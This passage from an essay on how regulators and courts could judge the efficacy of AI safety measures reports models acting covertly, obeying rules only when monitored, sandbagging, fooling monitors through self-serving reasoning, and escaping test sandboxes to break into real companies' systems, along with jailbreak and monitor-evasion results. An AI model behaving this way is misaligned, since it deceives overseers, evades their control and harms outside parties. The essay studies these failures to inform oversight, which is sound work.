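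The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of dangerous biology, and their performance in unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. The researchers then tried to restore the dangerous knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

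The filtered models could still use a relevant passage when the researchers included it in the question, as a model with a search tool might use one it found. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, and the two safeguards worked well together. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

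Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original biology test, so the researchers removed questions that a model could guess. Even without those questions, the test measures knowledge of facts, and making a weapon takes much more than that.

Filtering is a good candidate for a measure that the law would require even without an efficacy figure, because it costs so little. If training a model costs £100 million, filtering adds less than £1 million. With the expected loss of £5 million a year in the earlier example, filtering would break even at an efficacy of 0.2 or less with a disproportion factor of 1, and 0.02 or less with a factor of 10. The developer would also have to count the value of any lost legitimate uses as a cost. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company which controls access to its model could recover some of these uses by giving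 trusted users a database of the missing material.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The released version was still much better at these tasks than the previous model, K3, which had solved 33.3%.

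Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much further training. This may be why the effect was modest, since cuts to the later training would not remove anything K3 had already learned.

The two scores come from a direct comparison, but they do not determine efficacy, which also depends on how the harm comes about. The number of solved tasks fell by about 10%. If an attack needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row, and each is an independent trial, the chance of success falls from 37% to 12%, an efficacy of about 67%. If the attacker can try ten flaws and needs only one success, an attack using either version is almost certain to succeed, and the efficacy of the cuts is close to zero.

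Attackers could also switch to another open model. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, only 4.8 percentage points below an uncut K3.1 Pro.

### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing a task badly. Covert actions fell from about 13% of tests to 0.4%.

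That figure would approximate the training's efficacy against covert behaviour if o3 acted the same way in tests and in use. But evaluation awareness may explain part of the fall, and such training might make a model both more honest and better at recognising tests.

Models often mention that they might be in a test. In the research-assistant scenarios, Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned step by step first. For the early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one advanced model because the model had mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

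More realistic tests make it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. Souly and colleagues built a close imitation of a real programming tool and ran ordinary tasks in it. When they asked models to distinguish these runs from real use, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still identified the sabotage scenarios more easily. A convenient chance to sabotage safety research is rare in ordinary work, so its presence can reveal that the scenario is a test.

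A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks about tests is an imperfect measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that as reinforcement learning continues, models reason more about how they will be graded. The paper's most likely explanation for some of its results is that this makes the models' stated reasoning a less reliable guide to their motives.

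Training can even make a model behave differently when it is unwatched. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) began with Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. They gave it a strong goal of helping as many people as possible and taught it how oversight works, but never showed it an example of behaving differently when unwatched. They then rewarded it for obeying company rules that conflicted with its goal. For instance, as a sales assistant, it had to recommend the expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one.

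Every rewarded session was monitored, so the model could earn full reward either by always obeying or by obeying only when monitored. Before this training, it obeyed 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not, depending on which of three settings it was in. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In at least 92% of cases where the model obeyed under monitoring, it treated obedience in its written reasoning as a way to keep the monitors satisfied.

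The researchers had implanted the goal that caused the gap between monitored and unmonitored behavior. A control model without that goal showed no gap in two of the three settings and a limited one in the third. The result replicated fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron family. The unmonitored model's deviation was also minor, as it was kinder to customers than the company wanted. The experiment shows that scores from monitored sessions can greatly overstate what training has achieved, but it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial models.

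*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that is fragile outside the test from one that deliberately behaves well during it.

### How much of a 97% fall a developer may claim

Suppose a developer has a result like the one for o3 but does not know how much of the fall comes from the model noticing the tests. If that share is *s*, the efficacy against covert behaviour is

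*e* = 0.97 × (1 − *s*)

If half of the fall comes from the model detecting that it is being observed, the efficacy is about 48%. If *s* could be anything from 0 to 1, the developer can claim only that the efficacy is between 0% and 97%. It could even be negative, because the training might have taught the model to behave worse when it does not detect observation.

The developer can narrow this range by looking at individual tests. In 1,000 tests, the original model acted covertly in 130 and the trained model in 4. If those 4 are among the 130, and the trained model did not recognise any of them as tests, the developer can exclude every test among the 130 that the trained model did recognise, treating its good behaviour there as no evidence that the training worked, and calculate the efficacy from the rest. For example, if the trained model recognised 65 of the 130, it acted covertly in 4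 of the other 65, so the training worked in 94% of them.

| Tests noticed, of the 130 | Tests left | Efficacy in those left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 97% |
| 65 | 65 | 94% |
| 90 | 40 | 90% |
| 117 | 13 | 69% |
| 123 | 7 | 43% |
| 126 | 4 | 0% |

Evaluation awareness could explain the whole fall only if the model noticed 126 of the 130 tests. But 126 is less than 13% of the full 1,000, and Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested at least twice as often as that in the British study. The developer therefore needs to know more than the overall rate of evaluation awareness. It needs to know whether the model noticed the particular tests that had tempted it before, which may well be the most conspicuous ones.

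The lower rows also rest on very few tests, and all the rows assume that the developer can tell when the model has noticed it is being tested. The developer could reduce the second problem by altering the model's internal signals so that it is less likely to treat a situation as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment in which this made a model behave more as it would in use. If the trained model's covert actions rose from 0.4% to 2% after such a change, the developer could claim an efficacy of about 85% (1 − 2/13). The true figure might be lower if the change only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

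How narrow the range must be depends on the decision. If the training cost £2 million a year and addressed the same £5 million risk as the monitoring system, it would break even at a 40% reduction in risk with a disproportion factor of 1. The developer would therefore have to adopt it even if the model had recognised 123 of the 130 tests as tests. If the model could be released only with a 90% reduction in risk, the developer would have to show that the model had recognised no more than 90 of them. The developer would also need evidence that covert actions in the tests resemble the ones that could cause a disaster, since a model might stop telling small lies and still conceal something much worse.

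## Tests of filters and monitoring

Developers also put safeguards such as classifiers and monitors around a model. They can measure fairly precisely how much extra computing these safeguards use and how many extra refusals they cause, but they know how well the safeguards work only against the attacks that testers have tried.

### Anthropic's classifiers

A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons, so it comes close to removing the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

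Anthropic trained one classifier to screen what users send and another to screen what the model writes, then tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts it had generated. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. That is an apparent efficacy of 95% (1 − 4.4/86), in addition to whatever the model's refusal training achieved. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

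Anthropic also asked people to attack the classifiers. In tests of an earlier prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and none obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got past all eight questions on the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

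Anthropic points out that the public test was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and because the company did not fix any weaknesses during the week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less computing. A simple check reads the model's internal signals during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. This takes 3.5% of the extra computing that the older design needed, or about 1% of the computing used to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a month of real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, but a retuned version of the old design had already reached 0.073%, so most of the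 improvement did not depend on the new design.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over some 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, a method that, on more than five of the eight questions, drew out at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Nobody got such answers to all eight. The older design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 in the new system and, if the attempts were independent, would have had a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the new system is cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

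The new design gives some protection against common-cause failure. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the internal check and the separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, although the check and the classifiers had all learned from similar data. Combining the check with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

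### The break-even sum with real costs

Suppose a developer spends £20 million a year on computing to answer a billion requests, and each extra refusal costs 10p in lost business and inconvenience. The 2025 classifiers would cost £4.74 million in computing and £380,000 in refusals, a total of £5.12 million a year. The 2026 version would cost about £200,000 in computing and £50,000 in refusals, a total of about £250,000 a year.

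Suppose also that the classifiers address a risk that remains after refusal training, and that the disaster would do £5 billion of damage, as in the earlier example. The table gives each version's break-even efficacy for different yearly chances of disaster. As before, the developer may leave the classifiers out if the figure is above 1.

| Yearly chance of disaster | 2025 version, *D* = 1 | 2025 version, *D* = 10 | 2026 version, *D* = 1 | 2026 version, *D* = 10 |
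|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.2 | 1.02 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 102 | 10.2 | 5 | 0.5 |

At a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a disproportion factor of 1, the 2025 version costs slightly more than the whole expected loss, so the developer could leave it out. The 2026 version is worth its cost if it removes at least 5% of the risk. The true efficacy could be far below the 95% test score and still exceed 5%.

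Some attackers would switch to another company's model. With classifiers that stopped 95% of harmful requests, the 2026 version's benefits would still equal its costs if about 94% of the people it stopped got the same help elsewhere. A developer might not be allowed to count this switching at all, since ONR tells companies to leave out risks outside their own business.

The result also depends on the size of the service. With a hundred times as many requests, the 2026 version would cost £25 million a year. If the risk also grew a hundredfold, the break-even efficacy would stay the same. But if the danger came from a few capable people who would use the model however popular it was, the risk would stay at £5 million. The developer could then leave the classifiers out at *D* = 1, but at *D* = 10 it would have to install them if they removed at least half of the risk. A large developer therefore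 needs to know whether its risk grows with its traffic.

### What outside testers have found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of several leading companies. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

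The effort needed to defeat safeguards had grown, at least for some models. AISI tested two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat the later model's. The comparison covers only two models, so it shows how well a model can be defended but not how fast the whole industry is improving.

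AISI found that simple, widely available methods still broke some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the safeguards on a single model took 5 hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that models anyone can download were about 15 times easier to compromise than models that stay on the developer's computers.

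More capable models were not noticeably safer. Across the models in one public competition, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the variation mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools replace some of the expert's work, the 2025 figures may overstate how much effort an attacker now needs.

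*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the American research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks on four leading models. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

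This is consistent with AISI's finding that every system fails eventually, because FAR.AI tested a limited set of attacks, held some back, and assumed an attacker who made little effort. For some models, an attacker with real expertise could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

These comparisons are useful to a court or regulator even without an efficacy figure. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. A company whose model can be broken for $58 would therefore struggle to argue that it could not practicably have done more. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard based on those defences. An inspector could treat it as a source of good practice, though it would carry less weight than a regulator's own guidance.

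### Why hours may be more useful than a success rate

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the same safeguards would stop 93% of attackers who tried once but 3% of those who tried 50 times.

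The time an expert needs to break a safeguard includes the time spent on failed attempts and on learning from them. A regulator can also compare it with the time a real attacker might be willing to spend, which relates it more directly to risk.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn hours into a reduction in risk. Testers work through a representative list of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester gets answered as the hours pass. The developer adds time for safeguards it has tested separately, such as banning an attacker's account. It then assumes that the safeguards delay attackers but do not change what they do. In symbols, let *U*(*t*) be the chance of causing the harm after *t* hours with an unguarded model, *G* the same chance with a guarded one, and *E* the time spent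 evading the safeguards:

*G*(*t* + *E*) = *U*(*t*)

The expected loss is the number of people who try each year, multiplied by their average chance of success and the damage each success would do. To calculate it, the developer also needs to know how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer must subtract the loss that would happen without the model, because safeguards on the model cannot prevent it.

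For a simple example with invented figures, suppose nobody could cause the harm without the model, and half of the remaining attackers give up after every 100 hours of work. If the safeguards add *h* hours to each attempt, their efficacy is

*e* = 1 − 0.5^(*h*/100)

An expert tester may be much faster than a typical attacker, so the table shows the efficacy both for attackers who are as fast as the expert and for attackers who take 20 times as long. The times are AISI's two results and the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers.

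| Time an expert needed | Attackers as fast as the expert | Attackers 20 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 2% |
| 7 hours | 5% | 62% |
| 30 hours | 19% | 98% |

At a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the 2026 classifiers had to remove 5% of the risk to break even, which corresponds to adding 7.4 hours to each attacker's work. A developer that needed a 90% reduction before releasing its model would have to show about 332 extra hours. Safeguards that take an expert 7 hours to break might therefore be worth installing but not enough to justify a release.

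The largest uncertainty is whether each attacker has to find a jailbreak independently. The tester who found the vulnerability in the 2026 classifiers took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours and found nothing else as serious. A typical attacker working alone might therefore need far more than 30 hours. If the successful tester published the method, other attackers would need only the time to read it, and the classifiers' efficacy would fall almost to zero until the developer fixed the vulnerability.

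In Clymer and colleagues' approach, testers keep attacking the model after its release, and the developer has a month to respond when the estimated risk rises. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the attackers' projects were slow. The delay would be much shorter for a harm that needs only a few answers from the model.

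The method also requires expert judgement about how many people would try, how persistent they are and how much an unguarded model would help them. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but think developers can choose cautious values. A price of $14,000 would not reassure a cautious developer much, because the inexperienced attacker in the paper's example can spend up to $30,000.

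A successful jailbreak may also help an attacker less than the hours suggest. AISI's tests do not check whether a beginner could use the answers. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, though others lowered it less. A developer that ignored this drop would understate the efficacy of its safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, and says that some developers and researchers have started to explore methods for estimating the remaining risk from the results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* supports this approach because it would let a developer set a pass mark for its safeguards according to the level of risk.

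### How often monitors catch bad behaviour

Monitors that watch a model's reasoning and actions have fewer published results than classifiers, and those results depend just as heavily on the attacks used. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI experiment with a retired monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The monitor read the full reasoning and actions of another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, during 30 computing tasks. The researchers had also secretly told Qwen to do something harmful, such as turning off a security check, and to avoid detection.

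With standard attacks, the monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of the successful harmful actions. When the researchers prepared the attacks more carefully, the same monitor missed up to 23%. A developer that ran only the standard test would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of at least 46.

This difference matters for some decisions but not others. The £2 million monitoring system in the earlier example had to remove 40% of the risk to break even at *D* = 1. If it caught 77% of harmful actions, staff would have to stop about 52% of those in time. If it caught 99.8%, they would have to stop about 40%. The developer might well manage either. But if the developer needed a 90% reduction before releasing the model, a monitor that caught 77% would not be enough even if staff stopped every action it caught.

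Monitors may also do worse on harder tasks. AISI asked models to underperform on purpose, then tested ways of detecting it. With small models, monitors that read the outputs and reasoning became less accurate as the tasks got harder, while detectors that read the model's internal signals worked well throughout. With a larger model that used tools on a more complex task, both kinds became less accurate. Models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and AISI suggests that monitors may fail to distinguish these from deliberate ones. A model trained to imitate a weaker one was also harder to detect than a model told to underperform.

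Such confusion produces false alarms, which are expensive when real sabotage is rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves sabotage, and a monitor catches 77% of these cases but raises an alarm on 1% of honest tasks. In a million tasks, it would catch 77 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 130 would be real. If each alarm cost £10 to review, the developer would pay about £100,000 per million tasks, and tired reviewers might start dismissing real alarms. A developer that reports its monitor's miss rate should also report the false alarm rate at the same setting, because a monitor can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging every task.

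## The record of deployed systems

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, and families have sued two chatbot companies over the deaths of users. These events show how safeguards fail outside a planned test, but they provide much less evidence of how often safeguards work, because people seldom record a harm that did not happen.

### Four break-ins during tests

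Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can attack computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a secret piece of text on another machine. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, among records the first search had missed.

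The models had their usual safety training. Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that protect its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The only other barrier was meant to be a closed network, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left it open. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits.

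Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task.

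Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it called the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intended. It identified recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran it from points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

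In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped. But when researchers re-ran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original stop was mostly luck, so anyone who judged the safety training by that incident would have overestimated its effect.

Anthropic also described an earlier decision about a mitigation of unknown efficacy, made while training Mythos 5. A few new exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic had little evidence that they helped and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It trained one version with the exercises and one without, although the two also differed in another respect. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the version without the exercises much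 more usable, so Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake. A version that it later trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). Like the employer in *Brown v Rolls-Royce*, Anthropic had considered the precaution and had reasons to doubt it. However, a useful mitigation would also produce a small difference within the usual variation if the test was too small to detect its effect.

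### Replaying the incidents with safeguards on

Anthropic ran the records of the first three incidents through safeguards that were not in place when they occurred. The cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three. The table gives the results for auto mode, which checks each action before a model takes it, and the offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
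|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Some, but only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor's flag rate rose from 1% to about 50%. With the reasoning included, the monitor had treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. A developer that counted safety training and this monitor as independent safeguards would have been wrong, because the same biased reasoning made both fail.

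The classifiers' perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because they reacted to the exercise's instructions, which asked for an attack. They would have stopped the test before it measured anything, so Anthropic leaves them out of such tests.

Easier precautions were available. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify that the network is closed, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what it must not access, and monitor each run in real time. Checking a network connection is very little trouble compared with the harm from a break-in at another company. Even without knowing exactly how much risk this check removes, a court could find that Anthropic should have done it.

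### Other developers and OpenAI's pause

Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Google has confirmed one too, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The problem is therefore not limited to one company's training methods.

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search was larger. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents (models working on tasks by themselves) had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

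OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training while the company extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the runs it monitors. If a developer spent £20 million a year on computing for those runs, monitoring would cost £4 million a year. For the £5 million yearly risk in the earlier example, monitoring would break even at an efficacy of 0.8 with a disproportion factor of 1, or 0.08 with a factor of 10.

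On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering of website look-ups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. A test of detection alone would have counted this as a success, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

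OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Output from the most capable research models also stops if the control becomes unavailable, whereas a fault in the railways' TPWS could leave a train unprotected.

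If somebody had used such a control as soon as they saw the September alert, the run would have ended within about 20 minutes instead of nearly three hours. That would have cut the exposure by almost 90%, but perhaps not the harm by as much, since a model can do a lot of damage in the first few minutes. OpenAI does not claim that its new barriers are unbreakable, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the things the company's testing models found.

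### Consumer chatbots

Chatbots supply far more data because hundreds of millions of people use them. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT might at first refer a suicidal person to a helpline, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented.

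An average over all conversations can hide how often safeguards fail in long ones. Suppose safeguards fail in 1% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, and 5% of conversations are long. The overall failure rate is just under 2%. But if half of the serious danger arises in long conversations, the failure rate weighted by danger is 10.5%.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, gives figures on an update to GPT-5. About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. On deliberately difficult conversations, satisfactory replies rose from 77% to 91%, so unsatisfactory ones fell by about 61%. Clinicians found 52% fewer unsatisfactory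 replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

These figures come closer to measuring efficacy than most test scores do, because OpenAI could estimate how often the danger arose and compare models with and without the improvement. But they measure departures from OpenAI's own guidelines, and nobody knows how many bad replies lead to an injury or how many good ones prevent one. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated, using difficult cases it had chosen itself, that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

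Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened and the conversations continued. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use by evading its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, in which case the detector and the refusal training each worked many times and still did not protect him. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without enough safety testing.

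Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including the claim that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026), which may limit what other claimants can recover.

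Lawsuits are also a skewed sample. A family may sue if someone dies and relatives find the conversations, but nobody sues when a chatbot persuades a person to call a friend. The cases can show that a safeguard failed badly, and sometimes why, but not how often it fails.

### Why ten incidents may mean a good or a bad mitigation

To work out efficacy from incidents, a developer needs to know how many harms would have happened without the mitigation, *m*, and what share of actual harms somebody notices, *d*. If it has recorded *k* incidents, then

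*e* = 1 − *k* / (*d* × *m*)

The table gives the efficacy of a mitigation after ten recorded incidents.

| Harms without the mitigation | All noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 200 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | Below 0 |

The £2 million monitoring system in the earlier example had to remove 40% of the risk to break even at a disproportion factor of 1. Ten incidents are consistent with an efficacy well above or well below 40%.

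A rising number of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a mitigation lets through 10 of 100 potential harms in one year. The next year more people use the model, and the mitigation lets through 20 of 400. Incidents have doubled, but efficacy has risen from 90% to 95%. Better monitoring can also raise the count by finding harms that the developer would have missed.

Estimating *m* starts with counting the opportunities for harm. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%. Its later search of 481 million records found seven such runs, or one in 69 million. But in most of those records, the model had no occasion to attack anybody. When Anthropic simulated a test with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic warns that its automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so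 the true rate is probably lower. The incident record is still compatible with a model that usually does harm when it has the opportunity, as well as with one that almost never does.

A developer can sometimes learn what would have happened without a mitigation by giving the same requests to an older model, as OpenAI did for mental health. For minor harms, it could withhold a new safeguard from randomly chosen users and compare the results. It could not responsibly do this with a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons, so for the most serious risks it has to rely on simulation and argument.

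Some harms go unnoticed even by the victims. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had detected the break-in. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026, but the authorities heard about it only in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases dating back to the previous October. In one, agents uploaded a workbook to a public site despite instructions to use only local files. California alleges that OpenAI has had at least 80 incidents and disclosed only 28, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

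Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by sampling it twice and counting how many they catch both times. The same method applied to Anthropic's two searches gives an estimate of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, which suggests that none remain to be found. But the method assumes that the searches were independent, and these two may have missed the same incidents because Anthropic ran both and used Claude to review the records in the second. The searches also covered only Anthropic's internal records, so they could not reveal what customers had done with its models.

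Legal reporting duties will produce more records, but usually only of serious incidents. These records would be more useful if developers also reported how many runs or conversations they searched, how they searched them, and how many attempts their safeguards stopped.

### After a failure is known

The law judges dutyholders on what they knew or ought to have known, so a failure changes what they must do next. After a failure, a repeat is foreseeable, and it is harder to claim that the existing safeguards are enough. That can settle a decision about another mitigation even when no one has an exact figure for efficacy.

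In the earlier example, the developer could leave out the £2 million monitoring system if its refusal training removed 90% of the risk, but had to install it if the training removed only 10%. If an incident shows that the training is much weaker than the developer believed, the monitoring may become compulsory.

OpenAI's statement on long conversations similarly shows that the company knew of the weakness by August 2025 at the latest. From then on, it could not rely on results from short conversations alone. For earlier deaths, claimants have to show that it already knew or should have found out. In *Baker* the trial judge allowed employers two years to act on new knowledge about noise, but they had to organise hearing protection across whole factories. An AI developer can often change its software in days, so a court would probably allow it less time.

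One company's failure can also alert others to a risk. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began its search and stopped all its cyberattack tests. After that, a developer that kept running such tests without checking its network could hardly call a break-in unforeseeable or argue that a short pause was impracticable.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, depends heavily on what the company knew or should have known. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their protections to run experiments, and "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Ignoring such signs implies that a company knew of the danger, but a company that missed them may still be liable because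 it ought to have known. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

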